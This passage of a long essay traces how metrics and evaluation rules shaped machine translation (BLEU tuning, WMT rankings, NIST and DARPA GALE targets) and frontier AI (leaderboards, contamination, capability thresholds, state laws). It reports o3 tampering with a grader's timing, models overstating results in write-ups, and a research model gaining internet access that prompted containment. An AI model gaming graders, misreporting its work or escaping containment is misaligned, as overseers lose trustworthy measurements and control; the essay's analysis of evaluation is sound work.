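4. It does the same for the other weights until no change helps. The system then translates the development set again, adds any new candidates to the lists, and repeats the process.

Suppose three candidates for a sentence have totals of 4 + *w*, 3 + 2*w* and 3*w*, where *w* is a weight. The first wins when *w* is below 1, the second when it is between 1 and 3, and the third when it is above 3. The program therefore has to consider only three cases for this sentence, even though *w* can vary continuously. Och, Thayer and Uszkoreit (2008), in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*, point out that this gives the exact error for every value of *w*, at least for the listed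 candidates. Chung and Galley, in *Direct Error Rate Minimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, objected that the lists cover only some of the possible translations, and ran the translation program inside the search.

None of this was cheating, because the test sentences were new and a handful of weights leaves little room for memorising. Tuning to BLEU improved translations when a higher score meant a better translation, but in other cases, such as when the references lacked a good synonym, it pushed the system towards the references' wording.

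How well a measure evaluated finished systems did not reliably predict its value as a training target. Translation edit rate (TER) counts the word edits needed to turn the output into the reference, relative to the reference's length. TER scores agreed well with human judgments of finished systems, but people tended to prefer the output of systems tuned to BLEU over that of systems tuned to TER.

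In DARPA's GALE programme, the official targets depended on HTER, which requires human editors, so teams needed something cheaper for daily work. Makhoul (2010), in *AGILE*, the third-year report of a team led by the company BBN Technologies, gives some of the team's gains in a combined score:

(TER − BLEU) / 2

The team lowered its combined BLEU and TER score by 0.4 to 0.8 points (lower is better) when it added the speech recogniser's transcripts, mistakes included, to the training text and paired them with correct translations. The combined score is somewhat harder to exploit than either measure alone, because a change that raises both BLEU and TER by one point leaves it unchanged. But a team that keeps whatever lowers the score is still optimising for it, even if people rather than a program make the choices.

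### Choosing among candidates with a neural metric

BLEU was only partly what Carroll feared. It requires a reference translation, so a system can't calculate it for a new sentence, and developers could use it only when preparing the system. Carroll had in mind a measure that applies directly to the translation. Neural quality estimation metrics do this by scoring a translation using only the translation and its source text. A system can therefore produce a hundred translations of a new sentence and output the one with the highest score.

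Developers can even use metrics that need a reference, by letting the other candidates stand in for it. This is minimum Bayes risk decoding. If the system has *N* candidates, *e*₁ to *e*ₙ with *n* = *N*, and the metric gives candidate *e* a score of *u*(*e*, *e*ⱼ) when *e*ⱼ is the reference, the system outputs the candidate with the highest value of

(1/*N*) × Σ *u*(*e*, *e*ⱼ)

With 128 candidates, this takes about 16,000 comparisons for each passage.

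*A journey of MT research* (Freitag, 2022) reported results for an English–German system that chose each sentence's translation from 1,000 candidates. The metrics BLEURT and YiSi compare meaning rather than exact wording. The last column is an error score from human evaluators, so lower is better.

| How the system chose its output | BLEU | BLEURT | Human error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.39 |
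| By BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.99 |
| By YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.84 |
| By BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.56 |
| Human translation, for comparison | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.34 |

Choosing translations by BLEURT cut the error score from human raters by about a third, but BLEU fell by nearly nine points, so a team relying on BLEU would have rejected its best method. BLEURT was no longer reliable for judging this output either, since it scored it above the human translation, which had less than a quarter of the errors. Choosing by YiSi raised the YiSi score and made the translations worse.

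Two years later, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, generated 128 candidate translations per passage with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and chose among them with the neural metric MetricX. The average MetricX score, on which lower is better, fell from 1.58 to 0.66. The score on another neural metric, XCOMET-XXL, also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5, although researchers had assumed that evaluating with a different metric would avoid the bias that comes from choosing and evaluating with the same one. Human raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Overall, they found the output chosen by a single metric no better than the model's ordinary output.

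Kovacs and his co-authors suggest that the metrics may prefer fluent but inaccurate candidates. The quality of the system's ordinary output probably matters too. The 2022 system's ordinary search left out words and translated too literally, so almost any sensible way of choosing among candidates had errors to correct. When the ordinary output is already good, fewer of the higher-scoring candidates are really better, and more of them score higher only because of the metric's mistakes.

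Using several metrics together helped. The researchers ranked the 128 candidates on each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. Human raters scored the translations chosen by the best combination of metrics significantly above ordinary output. A candidate that scores well because of a fault in one metric will usually rank lower on the others, unless they have the same fault.

### Automatic and human ranks at WMT

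In the 2024 WMT campaign, optimising for the metric probably made a very good system look more dominant than it was. Unbabel-Tower70B came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs. Human judges made it a winner in eight, counting ties, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet won in nine, according to *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024). The paper says the likely reason is that Unbabel-Tower70B chose its output with COMET, which the organisers also used for the automatic ranking.

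The gap was wider in 2025. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a fairly small model with seven billion parameters, ranked first on automatic metrics in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also judged. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that its developers had trained it with rewards from XCOMET-XXL and from GEMBA, a set of instructions for using a language model as a judge. Three of the five metrics averaged in the organisers' ranking were closely related to these. The organisers had included GEMBA partly to reduce the bias towards systems that use a metric to choose their output.

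Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first by automatic scores in 15 language pairs, but it had the highest human score of any machine in only one of them, English–Korean. Its median place by human score was fourth. The table shows six of the 15 pairs, all from English, with human scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Target language | Place among machines by human score | Human score | Best machine's human score |
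|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2nd | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Czech | 2nd | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Icelandic | 4th | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Estonian | 5th | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 7th | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | Joint 12th | 3.2 | 77.0 |

For Chinese and Czech the difference hardly matters. A median rank of fourth is impressive for such a small model, and it did best among the systems that kept to the campaign's limits on size and data. The model was still good after training on metrics, but anyone who relied on the automatic ranking would have chosen the wrong system for Icelandic by 14 points.

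The automatic ranking failed more seriously for Egyptian Arabic. Its top four systems all had human scores below 4, while GPT-4.1, which it ranked tenth, scored 77. The organisers noticed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and that quality-estimation metrics would probably miss this because their input doesn't specify the target language. One of the five metrics, GPT-4.1 used as a judge, did better with a prompt that named the target language. It gave its highest scores to Gemini 2.5 Pro, itself, Claude 4 and Command A, which were all among the human judges' top five machine systems. Averaging its scores with the other metrics hid this agreement with the human judges.

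The human scores also have faults. A researcher who re-examined part of the Serbian results found that the annotators had missed obvious errors and marked correct passages as wrong. But Shy-hunyuan-MT stayed near the top in both versions of the results, behind Gemini, so these faults do not explain the gap, at least in that language pair.

The organisers also used the automatic ranking to choose which systems people would judge, because they had the resources for only about 18 per language pair. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* explains that the automatic rank became the official result for the rest. A system tuned to the metrics could therefore take the place of a better one, which human judges would then never see.

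### What NIST's rules prevented

NIST had to protect its evaluations from leakage while sending the test text to the people it was testing. The rules in NIST (2008) and later plans addressed several ways a result could mislead.

Scores could differ because teams had unequal training data. Teams in the "constrained" track could train only on listed data, so differences in score there came mainly from the methods. Google entered both tracks in 2008. Its Arabic system scored 0.456 with the listed data and 0.477 with more, so extra data alone added about two BLEU points, more than the gap between the first and third teams in the constrained track.

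Cut-off dates for training data kept systems from learning about the events in the test from other reports. NIST's *BOLT Activity A Machine Translation Evaluation Plan for Phase 1* (2012), written for the DARPA programme that followed GALE, went further. Teams needed DARPA's permission to use outside data, and had to declare it by 15 May and share it with their rivals by 30 May, before receiving the test in late June.

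NIST relied on secrecy and rules of conduct to protect the test itself. Its 2015 plan banned people and programs from examining the test data before a team had submitted all its output. Teams that translated recorded telephone calls had to finish before they received the transcripts. If a team debugged its system after submitting, NIST left the new score out of the official results. Otherwise, a team could have used its first score to find mistakes, then reported the second as if it came from an unseen test.

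BOLT's test set contained about 200,000 words in each language, and NIST planned to keep it secret throughout the programme. Human editors would correct the output for only about 20,000 of those words. This saved money, and a team tempted to improve its output by hand would not have known which passages to work on. The teams still needed to learn from their errors, so NIST arranged for the editors to correct the output for another 5,000 words from the development set and gave those corrections to the teams.

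When each year's hidden test is new, scores can rise just because the test is easier. In 2008 NIST therefore distributed a second test set, called the "progress" set, which it planned to reuse over several evaluations. Teams had to translate it, submit the output, and then delete the source text, their translations and every file derived from them. Nobody could verify that they did. NIST gave each team its score but did not publish the scores that year.

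Frozen systems were a stronger solution to the same problem. After the 2012 tests, each BOLT team had to install a copy of its system at NIST, which would check that the copy ran and then store it. With such a copy, an evaluator can run last year's system on this year's text. If the new system does better on the same text, the improvement is real even if this year's text is easier.

NIST also limited a team's chances of getting a good published score by luck. In 2008 a team could enter up to four systems per task, but it had to choose one as its primary system before seeing the scores, and the public report gave results only for primary systems.

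These rules worked against leakage and selective reporting, but teams could still tune their systems to BLEU without seeing the test. NIST partly addressed this by publishing other metrics alongside BLEU. In the constrained Arabic track in 2008, Sakhr ranked 16th of 19 by BLEU but fourth by METEOR, which gives credit for synonyms and different forms of the same word. In 2015 NIST had no official primary metric, which made it harder for teams to know what to optimise.

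### Optimising for votes and graders

The rule about primary systems is clearly relevant to the votes on Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) describes how a few companies privately tested several versions of a model and published only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. In their simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, enough to turn an even contest into one the model wins 57% of the time. Many developers did not know that private testing was possible.

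Some of this gain is luck. If 20 versions are equally good and each receives 3,000 votes, their ratings will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about six points, and the highest will be about 12 points too high on average. A 50-point gain therefore requires either far fewer votes or versions that differ in how much voters like them. The part of the gain due to luck should shrink as new votes arrive after publication, but the part due to voters' preferences will not. Choosing the version that voters prefer is much like choosing the translation with the highest BLEURT score. It probably improves the model somewhat, but it also selects for whatever voters reward by mistake, such as length and formatting.

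Frontier models can also exploit a grader themselves. A translation system had no information about how its output would be scored, and researchers tuned it. A model working as an agent can read files, run programs and sometimes find the scoring code. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had tried to game the scoring in 39 of 128 runs, or about 30%, on one set of AI research tasks. In some of these tasks, the model was supposed to speed up a program but instead interfered with how the grader measured time. On a broader set of software tasks, METR found such attempts in only 8 of 1,087 runs.

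Those rates probably differ because o3 could see the scoring code in the first set. A simple precaution is therefore to deny the model access to the grader. The figures include only the attempts that METR detected, so the true rates may be higher. An evaluator also has to decide how to score such runs. Counting them as successes overstates what the model can do, but counting them as ordinary failures hides behaviour that is important to a safety evaluation.

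### Leaked answers

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is harder to avoid when developers train on much of the public web. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the leading test of AI programming, has 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and must change the code so that a set of tests passes. The original programmers' fixes are on the web, along with much of the discussion about them.

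OpenAI helped create the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in 2024 by paying programmers to check the problems. In February 2026 it withdrew its support, saying the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI records in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

The two faults make each other worse. A test may pass only if a new function has the same name as in the original correction, even though the description never mentions that name. A model that solves the problem from scratch will almost certainly fail such a test, while one that has memorised the original correction may pass. Like errors in an answer key, these unfair problems matter most once the leading models can solve nearly all the fair ones, and they then favour the model that has memorised more of the answers.

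*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) describes a different kind of leak. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

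Nobody had leaked Epoch's test, but the researchers had published a useful idea, and the newer models had learned it. Once the idea was public, the test measured recall and engineering rather than invention, so the newer models' higher scores are not evidence that AI had become more inventive. A contaminated test can still show what a model is unable to do. Even with this advantage, the newer models did not fully solve the task, which is evidence that some of the difficulty lay in carrying out the idea.

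### Which of NIST's rules still work

Restricting the training data is now practical mainly for small models. WMT still has a constrained track for systems with publicly available weights and up to 20 billion parameters, built using only public data and models. Even there, a team may start from a public model whose training data outsiders cannot list. The leading companies' models are outside the track.

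NIST set a cut-off date for training data and used newer material for the test. An evaluator of a finished model can still use a cut-off date by collecting material that appeared after the model's training ended. For its 2025 test, WMT took news articles from February of that year and social media posts from March and April. This protection ends when the next model arrives, as Epoch found, and it fails immediately if the model can search the web during the test. A text that recently went online can also be old. WMT chose two Japanese stories partly because a digital library had added them recently, but their author had written them in 1938 and 1942.

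Asking developers to delete the test protects it much less than it did in 2008. Someone who tests a commercial model over the internet sends every question to the company's computers and can't check what the company keeps. A promise in a contract helps, and so does keeping the answers off its computers, but a company with the questions can pay experts to answer them. The stakes are also higher than in 2008, when a translation team that cheated on the progress set would only have gained a better score that NIST did not publish.

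Withholding test questions and freezing the system still work when the evaluator runs the model. This is easy with downloadable weights, because a downloaded copy doesn't change. For a closed model, the developer has to hand over a copy or let the evaluator use one on secure computers. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation follows this approach. If the developer runs the test itself, outsiders must trust that it kept the questions out of training and tested the same model it published.

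Even when a test's questions stay secret, its scores reveal a little about them. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model to a secret test of 500 questions, and each version has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 74% on average. Versions of the same model tend to miss the same questions, so the real effect would be smaller, but the developer can repeat the process every month. NIST required each team to name one primary system before seeing any scores. This rule prevents the problem with very little effort, and it works as well for a frontier model as it did for an Arabic translation system.

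## Pass-or-fail targets: DARPA's GALE programme and today's capability thresholds

In 2005 DARPA started GALE (Global Autonomous Language Exploitation), in which a low score could end a team's contract, whereas nobody lost funding for a low score in NIST's open evaluations. Developers of frontier models now set pass-or-fail lines for their own products, called capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In both cases, someone has to make a yes-or-no decision based on an uncertain measurement.

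The news item *DARPA: Translate This* (2005) lists three programs DARPA wanted. One would translate foreign speech into English text and another would translate foreign text, both with 95% accuracy. The third, a "distillation engine", would pick out useful facts as well as people could. The material would range from newswire to talk shows, blogs and telephone calls, mainly in Arabic and Chinese. DARPA hired three teams, led by IBM, SRI International and BBN Technologies, for up to five years. Bergstein (2006) reported in *High tech federal agency trying to build a better translator* that DARPA could drop the weakest team each year or close the whole programme.

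### Counting an editor's corrections

A pass mark needs a scale on which 75% means roughly the same thing every year, which BLEU could not provide. DARPA chose HTER, the human-targeted translation edit rate. An editor receives the machine's output and one carefully checked human translation, and changes the output as little as possible until it has the same meaning and is just as easy to understand. A program then counts the changes:

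HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + moves) / words in the human translation

Moving a string of words counts as one edit, however long the string and however far it moves. In an example from *Edit Distance*, the NIST paper by Przybocki, Sanders and Le that prepared the method for GALE, the machine's output began "To bring an end to military conflict on October 6" and continued, without a subject or a verb, "on a a comprehensive blockade against Palestine". The editor kept the first seven words, moved "on October 6" to the end, and changed the rest to "the Israeli military began a comprehensive blockade against Palestine".

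The editor inserted a comma and three words, replaced the second "on" with "began", deleted the extra "a" and moved "on October 6" to the end. That makes seven edits, since the comma counts as a word. The human translation had 20 words, so the HTER is 7/20, or 35%.

Unlike BLEU, HTER does not penalise a good synonym, because the editor has no reason to change it. Like Carroll's raters who knew no Russian, the editors work only from English, so they cannot notice a mistake in the human translation. DARPA therefore had several translators work on each text and an adjudicator settle their differences.

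DARPA reported the result as "accuracy", which is 1 minus HTER. Olive, the programme's manager, illustrated it with a sentence about an assassination by the military wing of "the Al-Qaeda Jihad Organization in Mesopotamia" in the city of Baquba. The machine translation had "the brothers in the military wing to regulate Al Jihad base" for the killers, "the country" for Mesopotamia and "penalty" for Baquba. Correcting the sentence took 11 edits in 33 words, so its accuracy was 67%.

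This translation scores 67% even though it loses the name of the group, the country and the city, which are probably what an intelligence analyst would most want to know. Most of the words it gets right are ones like "the", "in" and "of". Every edit has the same weight, so replacing "penalty" with "Baquba" lowers the score by the same amount as replacing "the" with "your". A score of 67% therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of the information is correct. The figure isn't really a share of anything, and it falls below zero if the output needs more edits than the reference has words.

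Counting all edits equally can hide serious errors even at the top of the scale. Suppose every sentence in a text has 20 words, including one "not", and a system drops each "not" but makes no other mistakes. Each sentence needs one edit, so the system scores exactly 95%, DARPA's final target. Real systems make more varied errors, and an average of one edit per 20 words would usually mean a very good translation. Olive's slides also mention a weighted version of the measure, but under NIST's plan for the later BOLT programme, all edits still counted equally.

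### How far the editors agreed

NIST tried the method twice before the first official test. In the first trial, four NIST scientists and a high-school English teacher volunteered to correct three systems' translations of ten Arabic news articles. They worked at 530 to 830 words an hour.

| System | BLEU | Lowest HTER from any editor | Highest HTER from any editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.31 | 25.1% | 27.9% |
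| Middle | 0.20 | 38.3% | 45.3% |
| Worst | 0.17 | 41.4% | 50.7% |

All five editors ranked the systems in the same order, although the ranges for the lower two overlap, so any one editor would have been enough to compare the systems. A pass-or-fail result depends more on the choice of editor. If the target had been 60% accuracy, the middle system would have passed with one editor and failed with the other four.

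DARPA's targets for text rose from 75% in the first year to 95% in the fifth, an average of five points a year. The editors in the trial disagreed by more than that, seven points, over the middle system. But they differed by only 2.8 points over the best system, which was about as good as GALE's systems were at the start, and NIST found that editors agreed more as translations improved. The method was therefore likely to become more reliable during the programme.

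In the second trial, a larger group of volunteers corrected Chinese news translated by two systems, and NIST compared the results with its own slow, careful ratings of adequacy. HTER's correlation with those ratings averaged 0.83, against 0.79 for the automatic metric METEOR and 0.76 for BLEU. Przybocki and colleagues saw a "suggestion of significance" in HTER's lead over BLEU because it was 2.45 times the standard error, but they used the standard error of only one of the two averages. Allowing for the error in both, and treating them as independent, reduces the figure to about 1.7. Each correlation also came from just ten documents. The trial gave DARPA a reason to prefer HTER, but the evidence that it tracked meaning much better than BLEU was weak.

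The official 2006 test used more elaborate editing. Several editors corrected each translation, reviewers revised the best of their work, and the lowest HTER for each segment (roughly a sentence) counted. *Rosetta*, a presentation on the work of IBM's team (Roukos, 2006), reports that IBM's error rate on Arabic newswire was 21.2% after the first pass and 19.8% after the second. Taking the lowest score for each segment reduced it to 16.5%.

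There is a good argument for using the lowest of the editors' scores. HTER is supposed to be the smallest number of edits that will repair the translation, so an editor who makes more has overestimated it. But adding another editor can lower this score but not raise it, so a pass mark has a fixed meaning only if the number of editors stays the same.

IBM also had its own editors correct 18 of the Arabic documents. The three teams' error rates on these documents were 19% to 21% with the official editors and 33% to 34% with IBM's, though both groups ranked the teams in the same order. With a target of 75% accuracy, all three teams would have passed on these documents with the official editors and failed with IBM's. IBM's editors may have had less practice at finding the shortest correction. A sponsor who changed editors between two years could have mistaken the effect for a large rise or fall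 in translation quality.

### Targets and results

The first-year targets were 75% accuracy for text and 65% for speech, up from the 55% and 35% that Olive gave for existing systems. BBN's team scored 75.3% on Arabic text and 75.2% on Chinese. The test had about 20,000 words of text in each language, so BBN passed the text target by roughly 60 edits in Arabic and 40 in Chinese. It beat the speech target by more, scoring 69.4% for Arabic and 67.1% for Mandarin. Bergstein writes that the results "largely met" DARPA's demands, which suggests that some scores fell short.

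DARPA took three months to announce its decision, and the teams meanwhile began work on the second year in case they were kept on. The agency kept all three because Olive and DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, judged that each had made enough progress.

They also made the test stricter by requiring a system to reach the target accuracy on a set share of the documents, so that good translations could no longer make up for bad ones. Suppose a system scores 98% on seven documents and 55% on three of the same length. Its average of 85.1% would meet a target of 85% average accuracy, but it would fail a target of 85% accuracy on 85% of documents, because only 70% of its documents reach 85%. The new rule suits analysts, who have to rely on the translation of whichever document they are reading.

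This kind of target also leaves more to luck when there are few documents. The newswire part of the 2006 test had 10,000 words in each language, or about 33 documents of average length. On a test of that size, a system has to succeed on 29 documents to reach 85%. A system with a long-run success rate of 90% on such documents would still fail nearly a quarter of the time. The teams also had trouble predicting whether they would pass. Roukos found that predictions of a newswire document's HTER from its automatic scores had a standard error of five or six points, and estimated that a team needed about 100 documents near the threshold to be confident of passing.

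The table gives the targets and results for three of the five years. The third-year targets come from Speech Technology's *GALE Winds Blow at BBN* and apply only to speech. The final figure comes from Boland's article *Fighting Words*, which is based on an interview with the DARPA manager Bonnie Dorr.

| Year | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75% for text, 65% for speech | BBN: 75.3% and 75.2% for text, 69.4% and 67.1% for speech |
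| Third | 85% accuracy on 85% of Arabic speech, 80% on 80% of Mandarin speech | BBN passed all four Arabic conditions, including two for text, but only one of four in Chinese |
| Fifth | 95% for text and speech | About 90% on unstructured Arabic audio, with "similar numbers" in Chinese |

DARPA set the same first-year targets for Chinese and Arabic, but by the third year its targets for Chinese were lower. Makhoul, who led BBN's team, reported that it passed the third-year target for Chinese web text and "came close" on newswire, broadcast news and broadcast conversation. He also said its results were the best of any team in both languages. If so, applying the rule strictly would have removed the best Chinese translation team, and probably its rivals as well.

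Makhoul's team studied the documents that had failed, listed the main causes of error and planned to concentrate on Chinese in the fourth year. The team had also found that human translators were less accurate in Chinese than in Arabic. This raises a doubt about the 95% target, because DARPA measured the machines against a translation that several people had checked, and a professional working alone might not have scored 95% against it either. A sponsor could have checked this by putting some human translations through the same editing.

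### What happened after a miss

Funding continued. DARPA gave BBN $14 million in July 2009 to continue its Arabic work, according to UPI (2009), and $17 million for the fifth and final year, according to Speech Technology's *BBN Works to Improve Rapid Foreign Language Processing*. IBM received $9.7 million to begin the fourth phase, with an option for a fifth, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Rosetta By Any Other Name*. SRI, the third of the original teams, says it later won a $7.1 million contract under BOLT.

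The final target became less definite. By 2006 Bergstein described it as 90 to 95%. *Soldiers Search Syntax*, Robinson's article from the middle of the programme, gave it as 85 to 95% accuracy in 90 to 95% of documents. UPI's figure in 2009 was at least 90%, and BBN hoped to reach 90% by the end of the final year.

DARPA dropped the original number from its budget requests in 2011. In February 2010, its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) still included a plan to reach "ninety-five percent translation accuracy and distillation that exceeds human performance" in the 2011 fiscal year. A year later, *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2011) gave the plan for the same fiscal year as "translation accuracy and distillation that exceeds human performance". In February 2012, *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2012) listed that second version among the year's accomplishments,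 without a score.

The first version required only the distillation to do better than people. Deleting "ninety-five percent" made that requirement appear to cover the translation too. Dorr's account supports the narrower reading, since she compared the systems with humans at answering queries. For translation of unstructured audio, she reports that errors fell from 35% to 10%, a large improvement but still short of 95% accuracy. The starting point of 35% matches the first-year target for speech. By Olive's figures, systems from before GALE got 65% of speech wrong, so the improvement over the whole programme was probably larger than Dorr's figures suggest.

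GALE cost about $51 million in the 2007 fiscal year, according to DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2008), and about $215 million from then to 2012. In its 2012 request, DARPA cut GALE's funding to zero for the following year and raised BOLT's to $44 million. The new programme dealt with informal language, which DARPA's *BOLT* describes as beyond the technology of the time. BOLT kept HTER as a measure. Under NIST's *BOLT Activity A Machine Translation Evaluation Plan for Phase 2* (2013), two editors corrected each document and the lower score for each segment counted. NIST also planned to check the editors' work by having bilingual judges rate the accuracy of the same sentences.

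The go/no-go targets gave the teams a deadline and DARPA a reason to ask hard questions. Officials then made a judgement instead of applying the targets automatically, at least for BBN. This was probably better for the research than a strict rule, given how much scores could depend on the editors. But it also meant that nobody could tell from the published targets what would happen to a team that missed them.

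### Capability thresholds

GALE teams wanted to reach their targets, so they had every reason to show their systems at their best. The developer of a frontier model usually has a commercial interest in staying below a capability threshold, because crossing it brings extra work and may delay a release. The developer can stay below it by not trying very hard to find out what the model can do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* have served as models for much of the industry. The table summarises one threshold from the 2025 version of each. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, and Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules.

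| Company | Threshold | What a crossing triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons of mass destruction | Stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model, a package called ASL-3 | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" |
| OpenAI | "High": the model could meaningfully help a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat | Sufficient safeguards before release; at the higher "Critical" level, during development too | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
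| Google DeepMind | The model could help actors with modest resources enough to add severe expected harm from such weapons | Tighter security and a safety review before wide release | The company's own governance bodies |

In each case the company sets the threshold, chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides what the results mean. Outside bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute test some models and report their findings to the developer. In GALE, by contrast, DARPA set the targets, NIST ran the evaluation and the teams only submitted output.

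These thresholds are described in words, and no score corresponds to them exactly. A company gives a model questions about virology, for example, or compares novices who have the model with novices who do not, and then has to judge whether the results amount to "significant" help. The thresholds describe what matters quite well, whereas under GALE a translation could be 75% accurate and still leave out what mattered most.

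The first important test of Anthropic's threshold was inconclusive. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

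This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain result. If the model is below the threshold, the company has spent money on unnecessary safeguards and its users have put up with some needless refusals. Failing to safeguard a model that is above the threshold could be far worse. Google DeepMind builds in a different kind of margin by setting an "alert threshold" below the actual one. Its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction in August 2025, so the model needed closer assessment before anyone could conclude that it had crossed the actual threshold. DARPA could have similarly allowed for its editors' disagreement by treating any score within three points of the target as undecided.

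Applying safeguards as a precaution is easy only while they are not too burdensome, and a later threshold in Anthropic's policy, for a model that could fully do the work of an entry-level AI researcher at the company, was harder to apply. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer establish that it was below the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools around it. People who work with a model every day may well assess it more accurately than a benchmark that has become too easy for it. But the sample was small, and the respondents worked for the company that made the model. Even if they had been 16 randomly chosen independent experts, their unanimous answer would be compatible with about a fifth of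 all such experts disagreeing.

### Revised thresholds

Companies have also changed their rules as their models approached the thresholds. In the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer had to cover theft of the model by sophisticated insiders. OpenAI's April 2025 framework removed persuasion from the list of abilities it tracks. The company also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Its requirements therefore depend partly on what competitors do, although a rival's release does not make OpenAI's own model less dangerous.

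Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, in the third version of its policy, when it dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The company said that models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the available tests could not settle whether they had passed them, and slower studies finished only after more capable models had appeared. It also argued that stopping alone would do little good if less careful developers continued. It committed instead to publishing regular reports on risk and a plan for improving its safeguards.

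Anthropic was more open about this than DARPA was about the missing 95%, since it published the change and gave reasons. Its reasons about measurement are credible, given how unreliable much simpler scores were in GALE. But uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is a stronger argument for caution than for a weaker commitment, and Anthropic reasoned this way itself in May 2025. The argument about competitors explains the change better, and improved tests would not address it.

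### OpenAI's pause

In the clearest recent case of a company stopping work, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). When work resumed, OpenAI had cut frontier training off from the live internet. Its strongest models now test the containment continually, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also added reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and before release.

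A threshold based on test scores might not have caught this, because the concern was something the model had done in the company's own systems. An incident is useful as a trigger because there is much less room to argue about whether it happened, but it comes after the failure. A company that relied on incidents alone would be betting that the first serious one is small enough to learn from, as this one apparently was.

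### Laws that rest on evaluations

American lawmakers have so far mostly required companies to publish thresholds and keep to them, rather than setting any themselves. The table covers three state laws and three federal proposals as they stood in early December 2026. It draws on *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026).

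| Law or proposal | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar frameworks, with incident reports within 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
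| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Government evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies, and liability for some harms that models cause |

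Under SB 53, a developer's framework must explain how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the state can penalise a developer that does not follow its own framework. This makes ignoring a published threshold riskier, but it may also encourage companies to write vague ones, since it is hard to prove that a company has broken a rule about "significant" help. The Illinois audits should make evasion harder, because an outsider will review the company's conduct every year. However, finding that a company followed its framework does not show that the framework was adequate.

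All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act comes closest to GALE's go/no-go decisions, because an official would have to approve or reject each advanced model. DARPA could pass a team by a margin of 40 edits, or keep one after a near miss, and the worst outcome was a wasted contract. A regulator would have to defend a rejection to a company that could lose a great deal of money, or an approval to the public if the model caused a disaster. It would need to settle in advance who does the testing, how many testers have to agree, and whether to approve or reject a model when too few do.

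## Measuring usefulness, and deciding what counts as the system

A translator considering working with a machine wants to know whether the job will take less time. BLEU and adequacy ratings don't measure this, because they rate only the output, while the time saved also depends on the translator. To measure usefulness, an evaluator has to test people and machine together, then decide how much of the result to attribute to the machine.

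### ALPAC's post-editing trial

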